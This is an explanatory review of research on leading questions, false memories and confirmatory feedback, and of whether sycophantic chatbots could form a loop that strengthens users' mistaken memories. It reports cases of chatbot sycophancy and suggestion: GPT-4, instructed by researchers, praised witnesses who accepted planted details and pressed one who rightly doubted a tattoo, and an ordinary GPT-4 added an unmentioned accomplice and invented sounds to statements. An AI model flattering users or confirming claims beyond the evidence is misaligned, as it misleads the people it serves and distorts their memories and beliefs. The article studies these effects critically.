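# Leading chatbot answers and their effect on what users remember, believe and ask next

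## How suggestion alters memory, and what a two-way loop would need

Human memory is reconstructive, meaning that people rebuild a past event when they recall it, using both what they saw at the time and what they heard or read afterwards. A suggestive question can therefore change what a person later reports. A *leading question* is one whose wording presupposes or favours a particular answer. The *misinformation effect* is the change in people's reports of an event after they meet false information about it. Most research on the effect concerns people questioning people, but many people now take their questions to chatbots, which are conversational programs built on large language models. Chatbots tend to agree with or validate users where the evidence does not warrant it, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. If a user's mistake leads a chatbot to agree, and the agreement strengthens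 the mistake, the two could reinforce each other.

An invented case shows how this might happen. A woman saw a delivery van hit a cyclist at a junction. The light was amber when the van crossed the line, but a week later she half remembers it as red. She describes the accident to a chatbot and asks whether the driver is at fault for going through the red light. The chatbot says she is right, that a driver who runs a red light is normally at fault, and that her clear recollection will help the cyclist's claim. She no longer asks about the colour, and her next question is how fast the van must have been going to jump the red light. A month later she wants help with an insurer's form. The chatbot has saved a note that she saw a van run a red light, and it puts the red light in its first draft.

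The loop in this case has four links, any of which could fail. First, the user's wording shapes the answer, as when she wrote "the red light" and the reply repeated it. Second, the answer shapes her memory or belief, because it appears to confirm something she only half remembered. Third, that memory or belief shapes her next question, which takes the red light for granted. Fourth, the chatbot's stored notes, which vendors call "memory", shape its later answers. The chatbot might instead have replied that it could not know what colour the light was. She might have disregarded its confirmation, or reconsidered the colour the next day.

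Psychologists have spent far longer studying how what people hear affects what they remember than studying any other part of the loop.

### The car-crash experiment

*False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (Battista, Lanciano and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and describes the three stages of the standard misinformation experiment. First, people watch an event, usually on film. They then receive information about it in a narrative or within a question, and some of them are given a false detail, such as a yield sign in place of a stop sign. Later, they answer questions about the original event, and the researchers count how often the false detail appears in their answers.

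In the best-known early example, the false information was a single verb. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, changing the verb for each of five groups of nine. The average estimate was about 41 mph for "smashed into", 39.3 for "collided with", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speed had much less influence than the verb. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and students estimated 37.7 mph for a 20 mph collision and 36.1 mph for one of the 40 mph collisions.

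This alone does not show that anyone's memory changed. A student who hesitates between 30 and 40 may simply take "smashed" as a hint to say 40, which Loftus and Palmer called response bias. To separate these possibilities, they ran a second experiment with 150 students and a film of a four-second multiple-car accident. The speed question used "smashed" for fifty students and "hit" for another fifty, while the remaining fifty got no question about speed. A week later they returned and, without seeing the film again, answered ten questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film contained none. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group with no speed question.

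Nobody had mentioned glass to the students, so if the verb had only raised their speed estimates, they would have had little reason to report glass seven days later. Loftus and Palmer checked whether the speed estimates could explain these reports and found that they could not, or not fully. Among students who had guessed between 6 and 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Comparing students with similar speed estimates reduced the gap between the groups from 18 percentage points to an average of about 12.

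The result is small for such an influential finding. The two verbs differed by only nine people, and 34 of the 50 students who heard "smashed" correctly said there was no glass. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a single attempt to repeat the finding. That 2017 study used a collision in sport and failed to replicate the result. A large international replication is under way, and Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* describes how hard it has been to reconstruct what the original researchers did. The wider misinformation effect does not depend on this one study. *The misinformation effect*, by Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, repeated a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues using a crash filmed inside the video game Grand Theft Auto. It describes the effect as robust and its mechanisms as still in debate.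 Loftus (1975) noted that the wording of a question also shifts what people report about their own experiences, not just about events they saw on film.

### Where a wrong detail comes from

The leading explanation is a failure of source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered detail came from, such as whether the person saw it or heard it from an interviewer. Memories don't reliably include their source, so people have to infer it. According to *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), they do this in two ways. One is a quick, intuitive judgment of whether the image is as vivid and detailed as a real memory. The other is a slower check of whether it fits with everything else they know about the past. A false detail can pass both tests if it is plausible and easy to picture. The person then remembers what the interviewer said but mistakes it for something they saw.

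In the van example, the woman would easily mistake the red light for a real memory, because vans do run red lights and after a few exchanges she has pictured one doing so several times. She also introduced the error herself, and there is some evidence that people's own assertions can mislead them. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, describe an experiment in which people performed some actions and only imagined others. Of 30 who then followed instructions to lie repeatedly that they had performed an imagined action, 16 later reported that they really had performed it. The result is more striking because they were lying at first, though the sample was small.

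McCloskey and Zaragoza raised the most serious objection in 1985, arguing that misinformation changes what people report but leaves the original memory intact. Suppose a film shows a man holding a hammer, a later text mentions a screwdriver, and a test offers "hammer" or "screwdriver". Without the text, someone who never noticed the tool would guess and be right half the time. After reading it, the same person picks "screwdriver". Someone else remembers both tools but picks "screwdriver" because they trust the text. Both people lower the misled group's score, though neither has lost a memory of the hammer.

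They changed the test to offer a choice between "hammer" and "wrench", a tool that had not been shown or mentioned before. If the misleading text had damaged the memory of the hammer, misled people should still have done worse than people who had read a neutral text. Across six experiments, they did only slightly worse, with 72% choosing correctly compared with 75%. On the ordinary test, the same kind of misinformation had cut the score from 72% to 37%.

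There have been two main replies. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) pooled several dozen experiments that used the modified test and found a small deficit after all. Lindsay (1990) tested the claim that misled people merely go along with the text. Before the test, he told participants that nothing in the text relevant to the questions was correct, so anyone who remembered reading about a detail had a reason to leave it out. When the text had come soon after the event and was hard to tell apart from it, people still reported its details as things they had seen. A source-monitoring error, unlike compliance, can explain this result.

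The objection survives in a milder form, which Battista and colleagues call the coexistence hypothesis. It holds that both versions stay in memory and the more recent one is easier to retrieve. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. It makes less difference to the loop than one might expect, because the next question depends on whichever version comes to mind. But it does affect whether a person can recover, because if the memory of the amber light is still there, the right prompt might bring it back.

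### Implanting whole events

Researchers have also led adults to remember childhood events that never took place. In the usual procedure, a relative supplies some true stories about the participant's childhood, and the researchers add a false one and tell the participant that all of them came from the family. An interviewer presses for details over two or three sessions. Loftus and Pickrell introduced the method in 1995 with a story about getting lost in a shopping mall, and six of their 24 participants came to report some memory of it.

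Later studies produced rates from 0% to 65%, partly because each team defined false memory differently. For *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (2016), Scoboria, Wade and colleagues had independent raters apply a single scheme to the original transcripts of 423 reports. The raters looked at whether the person accepted the story and never rejected it, added details beyond those suggested, described images, gave a coherent account, expressed emotion and spoke of remembering. By this scheme, 30.4% had a false memory, and another 23% accepted the event to some degree but did not meet the standard for a memory. The false memory rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included facts about the person's own life and an exercise in imagining the event, but no photograph of it.

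Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the original study with 123 people in Ireland, after excluding 63 others whose relatives thought they might really have got lost. After reading the false story, 15% of participants reported a memory of it. This rose to 19% at an interview one to two weeks later and 35% at a second interview after a similar gap. Coders classed 33 of these memories as partial and 10 as full. But when the researchers asked participants directly, only 14% said they remembered the event. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened.

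The same experiment gives 14%, 35% or 66%, depending on whether one counts people who say they remember the event, people coders judge to remember it, or everyone who either remembers it or believes it happened. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the transcripts of the 43 people with coded false memories. On average, these people explicitly recalled fewer than two of the story's six main details. One in five of those with "full" memories did not recall being lost. Half of the 43 described something that might really have happened to them, such as getting lost somewhere else. When Andrews and Brewin excluded these cases and used stricter criteria for remembering, the rate fell to about 4%.

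Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, replied that we should expect false memories to contain scraps of real ones, because that is how memory reconstruction works. Murphy and Greene objected to the choice of the six details. One was the child's age, which none of the people with full memories had mentioned in their accounts, according to Drouin, Ross and Cornelius's (2025) review of the dispute, *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*. The coding is also unreliable in both analyses. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point out that agreement between coders was as low as 0.60 in the replication and 0.49 in the reanalysis, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

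The 4% is probably too low, since many true childhood memories would fail the same test. The 35% is probably too high as a measure of remembering, given how few participants agreed with the coders. If "memory" has its everyday meaning, the participants' own figure of 14% is preferable. Belief may be enough for the loop, though, because the woman can ask a question that assumes there was a red light without picturing it. Greene and colleagues cite strong evidence that people's behavior depends more on believing an event happened than on remembering it.

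There are good reasons not to apply these rates directly to chatbots. Szojka and colleagues stress that the procedure is elaborate. It uses a ready-made story, a trusted relative as its supposed author, true stories placed around it, and repeated attempts at recall. A chatbot has no relative to cite. Also, 85% of participants in the Irish study picked out the mall story once they learned that one of the four was false, which gives some reason to hope that warnings would help. However, the growth from 15% to 35% suggests that repetition accounts for much of the effect, and returning to a subject several times is an ordinary way to use a chatbot. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) argue in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that false memories appear even after a few short, low-pressure interviews and become richer with each one.

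### When someone confirms a wrong answer

In the studies so far, the researcher supplied the false information. A sycophantic chatbot usually tells users that their own version is right instead. Psychologists call this confirmatory feedback, whether or not the person's answer was correct, and the experiments on it are the nearest human parallel to sycophancy.

In an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues, described by Greene and colleagues, all participants heard false childhood stories that supposedly came from their parents. With little further pressure, 27% had developed a false memory by the third interview. When the interviewers also praised or reinforced any detail participants offered, led them through guided imagery and urged them to try harder, 56% did. Because the interviewers used these techniques together, the effect of reinforcement alone is unknown.

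Zaragoza and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, isolated the effect of confirming a witness's guess. They showed people a film clip and then asked about things that had not happened in it, such as where a character was bleeding after a fall that drew no blood. Participants had to answer, by guessing if necessary, and often protested that they did not know. The interviewer told them that some of these guesses were correct and made only a neutral remark after others. A week later, participants were more likely to remember the confirmed guesses as part of the film, and more confident about them. One to two months later, they were also more likely to mention the confirmed guesses unprompted.

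Approval can also change how sure people are without giving them anything new to remember. Wells and Bradfield (1998) showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to find him in a set of photographs. He was not in any of them, so all 352 participants who made a choice chose an innocent man. The experimenter told some of them they had identified the actual suspect, told others the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. Those who heard they were right remembered having been more certain when they chose. They also reported a better view of the gunman and a clearer memory of him, though everyone had watched the same video. The effect was as large among participants who denied that the feedback had influenced them as among those who admitted it. In a second experiment, people who had stated their certainty before the feedback shifted less, although not on every measure.

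Disagreement also affects people's answers. Battista and colleagues describe a long-standing measure of suggestibility that covers both "yield", the tendency to go along with leading questions, and "shift", the tendency to change an answer after negative feedback. People change even correct answers when an interviewer implies that they were wrong. A chatbot that constantly contradicted its users could therefore do harm too, so one that doesn't agree with them is not necessarily a safe baseline.

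These experiments measure different things. *Memory* is what a person recollects, *belief* is what the person holds to be true, and *confidence* is how sure the person is. They often change together, but one can change without the others. Half of the Irish participants believed that the shopping-mall episode had happened but had no memory of it. Greene and colleagues recount the reverse case of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who kept a vivid image of a nanny fighting off his kidnapper long after he learned that she had invented the attack. Wells and Bradfield changed people's confidence while their choice of photograph stayed the same. False information can also alter both the memory of an event and a judgement about it. Battista and colleagues showed 184 students a video in which a professor touched a student by accident, and told some of them a day later that the professor was under investigation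 for harassment. Those students made more memory errors and also judged the touch to be more inappropriate. So a trial in which a chatbot changes someone's opinion does not show that it changed what the person remembers, and a rise in confidence does not show a change in either opinion or memory.

### Why chatbots agree, and what the loop adds

How training produces sycophancy is fairly well understood. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train a second model to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot towards responses that the second model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards whatever people approve of, which is usually a correct and helpful answer. But a rater who shares the user's mistake will mark down the correction,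 and a rater who cannot check the facts may judge the answer by its tone. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in such preference data that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Questions about a user's own past are especially difficult. A chatbot can often correct a user who gets a capital city wrong, because it has relevant training data, but it has no data about the colour of a light at a junction last week. Any confirmation goes beyond the evidence, however reasonable it sounds, and no rater could have caught the error either.

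The human experiments tested influence in only one direction. Loftus and Palmer's students did not choose the next question, and the interviewer's script stayed the same whatever they answered. A two-way loop needs a changed memory or belief to alter what the person asks, and the altered question to draw a more slanted answer. Even then, the total shift may be limited. Suppose each round adds a fixed fraction of the previous round's shift. If the fraction is one half, the shifts shrink quickly and add up to twice the first one. If it is nine tenths, they add up to ten times the first. If it is one or more, nothing inside the loop stops the process, and the belief strengthens until the person is certain. Most experiments, including those in which a chatbot takes the interviewer's role, have made only a single measurement of a single answer, which cannot distinguish these cases.

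## Chatbots that question witnesses to a filmed event

Fifty years after the car-crash experiment, Loftus helped run a similar one in which a chatbot asked the questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 adults recruited online a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop, which lasted two and a half minutes and could not be paused. The researchers said only that they were studying what happens when people view video coverage of a crime, since anyone who knew the real purpose might have watched for tricks. Participants then played Pac-Man for a couple of minutes before the researchers assigned fifty of them to each of four conditions.

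The control group answered no questions at this point. A second group filled in an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. A third group got the same questions from a program that the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot, which followed a script and did not comment on the answers. The fourth group also got the questions from a "police chatbot", but this one was generative and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to comment on each answer.

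After another short break, everyone answered 25 new questions about what they had seen, on a scale from 1 for "definitely no" to 7 for "definitely yes". Five of the questions were about the false details, and the researchers counted any answer to these above the midpoint of 4 as a false memory. Participants answered the same 25 questions again a week later.

Each misleading question was worded as if a false detail were true, but was about something else. One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A witness could answer yes or no without considering the car. The other four questions introduced a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo in the same way. When a participant said there was a camera, GPT-4 replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably recorded the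 robbers' vehicle. It added, "Your attention to this detail is commendable".

### The results on the day and a week later

| Condition | False memories out of five, same day | One week later | Confidence in false memories (0 to 3), same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
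| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

On the first day, the survey doubled the number of false memories, which is the ordinary misinformation effect. Asking the same questions through a scripted chatbot made no clear difference (P = 0.59). The generative chatbot produced the most false memories, an average of 1.82 out of five. That is 36.4% of answers, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the percentage of users who were misled.

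The comparison between the two chatbots matters most for the loop, because both asked the same questions but only one responded to the answers. The gap between them was 0.48 of a false memory per person. If the two chatbots really had the same effect, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about four times in a hundred (P = 0.0395). Chan and colleagues had predicted the difference, which counts in its favour. But the published averages and spreads are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from roughly zero to one false memory. The paper also names two corrections for making several comparisons at once, one in its methods and another alongside its results. Under the stricter one, the Bonferroni correction, the gap would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

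The best-known result, that the generative chatbot induced over three times as many false memories as the control condition, holds only for the first day, when the ratio was about 3.4. A week later the ratio was 1.8, because the control group's average had nearly doubled while the generative group's had barely changed. The absolute gap shrank from 1.28 false memories to 0.82. By then, the generative group's lead over the survey and scripted groups was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.15 and 0.10). It may still have been real, since a difference of this size can easily go undetected with fewer than fifty people per group.

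The first day's test is the most likely reason that people in the control group started to remember a car nobody had told them about. It asked whether they saw the robbers arrive by car and whether one robber had a tattoo. A week later, these details may have felt familiar, and some people may have forgotten that they came from a questionnaire. Chan and colleagues also suspect source-monitoring errors, but they attribute them to suggestions made during the intervention, which the control group never received, or to people's own imagination. Another control group, tested only after a week, would have shown whether the first test contributed to the false memories.

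The number of false memories held steady in the generative group and hardly changed in the scripted group. Chan and colleagues take the generative group's result as a sign that chatbots plant unusually stable false memories, but the scripted group's similar result makes it a stretch to credit GPT-4's comments. An average can also stay the same while one person forgets the tattoo and another starts to remember it. And the most suggestible people may have accepted the false details on the first day, which would leave less room for the count to rise.

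To measure confidence in false memories, the researchers subtracted 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, so that a 5 scored 1 and a 7 scored 3. An average below 1 is possible only if it includes zeros for false details that people did not accept. The score therefore rises when false memories become more common, even if nobody becomes surer of them. On the first day, the generative group scored about twice as high as the control group but not significantly higher than the other two misled groups. A week later it was significantly above the scripted group as well. Participants leaned towards the false details but were much more confident in their true memories, which scored about 2.2 in every group on the first day.

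### Whether agreement caused the false memories

Chan and colleagues call sycophancy "a critical factor" in these results, but their experiment cannot establish that because they instructed the chatbot to behave this way. When an answer matched either the truth or the planted detail, GPT-4 was to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence". When an answer did not match, the suggested phrases included "not consistent with what most people said". The instructions also encouraged it to stress the importance of details and add further observations. The experiment therefore measures what a chatbot can do when told to reinforce errors, not how often an ordinary chatbot would do so.

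In some conversations GPT-4 disagreed with the participant. One participant answered, correctly, that they were not sure any robber had a tattoo. GPT-4 replied that this did not match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a few people had noticed it. The participant later reported seeing one. This looks more like the negative feedback that makes people abandon correct answers in suggestibility tests than like agreement. The average of 1.82 includes both people GPT-4 praised for accepting a false detail and people it pressed for doubting one.

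GPT-4's comments differed from the scripted chatbot's silence in ways other than agreement. They repeated the false detail, which alone can strengthen a false memory. They often elaborated on it, and they cited evidence that the police supposedly held. Any of these might explain the extra 0.48. The researchers could not isolate the effect of agreement because they had no generative chatbot that commented at similar length without taking a side. Ideally, they would also have had one that corrected mistakes.

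The experiment also reversed the usual roles. The chatbot introduced the car and the witness could only answer, whereas in the van example the woman mentions the red light herself. Because the 25 questions were fixed in advance, a participant who had come to believe there was a car could not ask about it. The experiment therefore tests only the second link of the loop, from the chatbot's answer to the user's memory.

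Even on the second link, it is somewhat unclear what changed. A participant who has just heard from a "police chatbot" that the evidence supports their answer has a reason to repeat it, whatever they remember. Wiechert and colleagues concluded that the results of their replication partly reflected demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers expect. Unlike Lindsay, Chan and colleagues did not warn people before the test, and they counted even a hesitant 5 out of 7 as a false memory, so some of the false memories they reported were probably beliefs or guesses.

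The researchers also looked for traits that made people more susceptible. Participants had more false memories if they were less familiar with chatbots, more familiar with AI in general or more interested in crime investigations. The first two results are hard to reconcile, and with sixteen measures in the analysis, they are weak evidence. How trustworthy participants found the AI made no clear difference.

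That last result fits newer experiments on human interviewers. In *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026), people learned a short narrative and then answered questions about it, some of which stated or implied something false. Participants rated interviewers as less competent, sociable and moral when their questions contained explicit falsehoods. But the ratings were not associated with how accurately people remembered the narrative, and misleading questions produced errors either way. If the same is true of chatbots, a user's general distrust of them may offer little protection against a particular false detail.

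### Errors slipped into a discussion or a report

There seems to be no direct replication of the robbery experiment yet, but much of the same team, including Loftus, has published a related experiment that adds an honest chatbot. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the control group did neither. The misleading versions mixed false points with true ones.

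Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that each condition had 36 people and that the articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote the summaries and held the discussions. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, ten real and five false, had been in the article. They could also answer "unsure".

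People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but according to Hedrih this increase was too small to rule out chance. The honest chatbot is the most useful addition because it produced fewer false memories than the misleading one, so merely discussing something with a chatbot cannot account for the effect. It is unclear why a conversation misled people more than a summary. The conversation may have held their attention better, or taken longer and repeated the false points more often.

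In this experiment, unlike the robbery one, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their memories than those in the other groups that received a summary or a discussion. In the robbery experiment, GPT-4 told people that their wrong answers were right. Here the chatbot introduced points that conflicted with the article, which may have left people with two versions and less trust in both. A chatbot that only inserts errors could then leave people unsure of their false memories, while one that also confirms their answers could make them confident in those memories. No one has compared the two kinds of chatbot directly.

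This second experiment is more limited in some respects. Participants were tested straight after the discussion, so the results do not show how long the errors lasted. They were recalling a text that had no personal importance to them and was their only source. Like GPT-4 in the robbery experiment, the misleading chatbot followed instructions to mislead.

Errors written by AI can affect memory even without a conversation. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report about it that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Two safeguards largely reduced these effects: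 having people actively check the report for errors, and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. A conference abstract by the same team, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. Most chatbot users have no such footage of the event they are asking about.

### A chatbot that improved later recall

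Chatbots can also help witnesses. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a program that takes a witness's first account when no officer is available. It follows guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, on the quick interview officers hold at or near the scene. ChatCharlie asks a prepared series of questions and stores the typed replies without assessing them.

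Ninety people watched a one-minute film of two robbers at a corner shop. Within ten minutes, thirty of them gave an account to the chatbot ChatCharlie and another thirty gave one to a human interviewer, who followed the same guidance as the chatbot. The remaining thirty gave no account. A week later, a single interviewer questioned everyone face to face, starting with a free account and moving on to more specific questions. Coders compared the answers with a list of 111 details from the film.

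The ChatCharlie group recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 52.5 for the group with a human interviewer and 38.2 for the control group, which had given no early account. The difference between the two interviewed groups is too small to say which kind of early interview was better. Both were also more accurate than the control group, with 89% of reported details correct in the ChatCharlie group and 90% in the human-interview group, compared with 85% in the control group. On average, the ChatCharlie group reported about 18 more correct details than the control group and made less than one extra mistake.

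Dando and Adam's table does not support their further claim that both kinds of early interview reduced confabulations, meaning details that were not in the film at all. The control group had the fewest, at 0.73 per person, followed by ChatCharlie at 0.87 and the human interview at 1.63. The table is also easier to reconcile with the accuracy percentages than the claim is. The evidence for better recall is strong, but the study gives no good evidence that ChatCharlie stopped people from inventing details.

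The benefit probably arose because recalling an event soon afterwards helps to stabilise the memory. ChatCharlie and the human interviewer both prompted people to do this. Dando and Adam cite similar gains from the Self-Administered Interview, a form that witnesses complete alone. The chatbot was thus a convenient way to prompt recall, but it may be no better than a well-designed paper form.

Straight after giving their first account, people who had spoken to a human interviewer rated their confidence in what they had recalled at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for people who had used ChatCharlie. A week later, confidence had dropped sharply in the human-interviewer group but stayed about the same among ChatCharlie users. Confidence did not predict accuracy at either point. Dando and Adam cautiously suggest that rapport with the human interviewer had made people feel surer than they should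 have. ChatCharlie made no attempt at rapport, but most commercial chatbots are much friendlier, so they may also make users overconfident.

Like ChatCharlie, the scripted chatbot in the robbery experiment asked prepared questions and passed no judgement on the answers, but its users accepted more than a quarter of the false details. The films and measures were different, so the numbers are not comparable, but the obvious explanation for the different results is the type of question. ChatCharlie invited people to describe the event in their own words, whereas the scripted chatbot had them say yes or no to someone else's description, parts of which were false.

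### How to ask without suggesting

The main rule of non-suggestive interviewing is that the details should come from the witness. The interviewer begins with the broadest possible question and becomes more specific only when necessary. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, set out five types of question from research on interviewing children. Applied to the van accident, they would look like this:

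| Type of question | Example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | As much as possible |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a van. Tell me more about that." | Often, to follow up what the witness has mentioned |
| Directive | "What colour was the light?" (once she has mentioned a light) | When open questions have not produced the detail |
| Option-posing | "Was the light red or green?" | Seldom, because it encourages guessing |
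| Suggestive | "How fast was the van going when it ran the red light?" | Never |

An interviewer can mislead a witness without meaning to, as the option-posing question shows. The light was amber, which is not one of the options, and a cooperative witness may choose the nearer one. The suggestive question is worse, because the witness can answer it without thinking about the colour. Chan and colleagues' five misleading questions are all suggestive questions. To learn how the robbers reached the shop, an interviewer could have asked the witness to describe what happened from the start, then followed up on whatever the witness said about the robbers' arrival.

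Interview protocols also prepare the witness. The protocol that Sun and colleagues describe, developed at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, starts with ground rules and rapport building. The child then practises by describing something else before the interviewer turns to the event. Ground rules typically include permission to say "I don't know" and to correct the interviewer. Without that permission, people tend to assume that a question has an answer and that they should give it.

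Interviewers must also be careful how they react to answers. They can encourage a witness to keep trying, but Dando and Adam note that witnesses may misread even appropriate encouragement. An interviewer might say "good" to thank a witness for making an effort, and the witness might think it means the answer was right. GPT-4 broke this rule in the robbery experiment by telling witnesses outright whether their answers agreed with the evidence.

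Human interviewers often break these rules, even after training, so researchers have tested whether a language model would follow them more consistently. Sun and colleagues showed a film to 78 children aged six to eight. For about half of them, ChatGPT wrote the questions and a researcher asked them. Untrained adults devised their own questions for the rest. ChatGPT's questions drew out as much correct information in total as the adults' questions. They also drew out less false information, mainly because there were fewer of them. The amount of false information per question was about the same, and the proportion of recommended questions did not differ.

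A later experiment suggests that the rules are harder to follow in a live exchange. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 with instructions to ask short, open-ended questions about one detail at a time and never to ask leading ones. It did very well with written excerpts from interviews, where 67.8% of its follow-up questions were open invitations, compared with 5.4% of those from psychologists. But when it interviewed simulated children, it asked an average of 17.7 questions of types that the guidelines discourage and only 8.7 of the recommended types. Professionals averaged 6.8 discouraged questions and 18.8 recommended ones.

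This comparison has some weaknesses. An algorithm classified GPT-4's questions while people classified the human interviewers' questions, and the algorithm agreed with human coders only about three-quarters of the time. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and newer models may well follow such instructions better. The model's age matters less for the robbery experiment, where the researchers dictated the harmful behaviour. Still, the large gap between the two tasks suggests that a chatbot that can write a neutral question when given a page of text may start asking suggestive ones after several turns of conversation, so a test of single questions could miss the problem.

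### When the witness decides how to use the chatbot

In all of these experiments, participants had no say in what the chatbot was for. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. Its 28 participants watched a 36-second security video of a confusing incident in a convenience store, in which a person in a helmet enters, people fall to the floor and a yellow liquid spills. Fifteen minutes later, they used GPT-4 in any way they liked to help them write a witness statement. Thirteen had the ordinary version. The other fifteen had a version with instructions based on a guide for investigators, which allowed it to ask what colour a vehicle was but not whether the vehicle was red.

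An hour after finishing their statements, the two groups did equally well on 50 factual questions, averaging 24.23 and 24.20. The instructions may still have had an effect, because with so few people the experiment could have missed a difference of about three points. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed memory. Zhou and colleagues had tried a condition without GPT-4 in a pilot study and found that people's recall changed over time even then.

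Users of ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly (P = 0.043), but this was one of four such comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. In the group with the investigator's instructions, people who felt they had a clear picture of the incident tended to score better on the factual questions. In the ordinary group, people who felt this way did not tend to score better, but they did tend to rate GPT-4's output as more accurate. If this pattern holds in a larger sample, it would mean that people who feel sure of a memory are readier to trust a chatbot's version of it, whether or not the memory is accurate.

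Participants' descriptions show that a chatbot can introduce suggestions without anyone planning it. After one user described the robbery to ordinary GPT-4, it asked whether an accomplice had been keeping watch, though the user had not mentioned one. In other cases GPT-4 added sounds to a statement about a silent video. People spotted obvious inventions like these and had them removed, but they were much less sure about plausible errors, such as the number of people present or the colour of their clothes, and tended to blame their own poor memory. One participant admitted leaving in details that GPT-4 might have added, because they didn't know how to correct them. Another thought that if you start out in the wrong direction, GPT-4 "will let you go further down the road".

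A few participants were less trusting. They used GPT-4 only to translate or tidy their English, and two of them pointed out that it had not seen the video. But even the more careful version could give false reassurance. One participant who used it said they had assumed they were right because it "didn't say I was wrong".

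## What users and chatbots each retain from a conversation

The witnesses in the robbery experiment talked to the chatbot only once, so any false detail that remained when they returned a week later had lasted in their own memories. When people use a chatbot regularly, its stored notes also carry over between conversations, so an error can persist in the user's memory, in the notes, or in both.

The effect of an error depends on whether it remains in the user's memory, the chatbot's notes, or both. If the woman who saw the van accident still believes the light was red, she will assume so in her next question, whether or not the chatbot has any notes. If she has since remembered that it was amber but the chatbot still has a note that it was red, the chatbot can repeat the error in a later answer. If the error is in both places, the note will seem to confirm her memory, even though it came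 from her.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

People who work with a chatbot often forget which parts came from it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people in the US and the UK to think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants used a chatbot for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half. When they used it, they had to paste in its words and could only delete from them, which kept its words separate from their own.

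About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each, they said whether they remembered working on it and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence were their own or came with the chatbot's help.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |
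| Self | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Self | 37.7% | 79.0% |

The last row is the most striking, since guessing would have been right half the time. People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words must often have claimed the idea as theirs. Their confidence in these judgements still averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves, and was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

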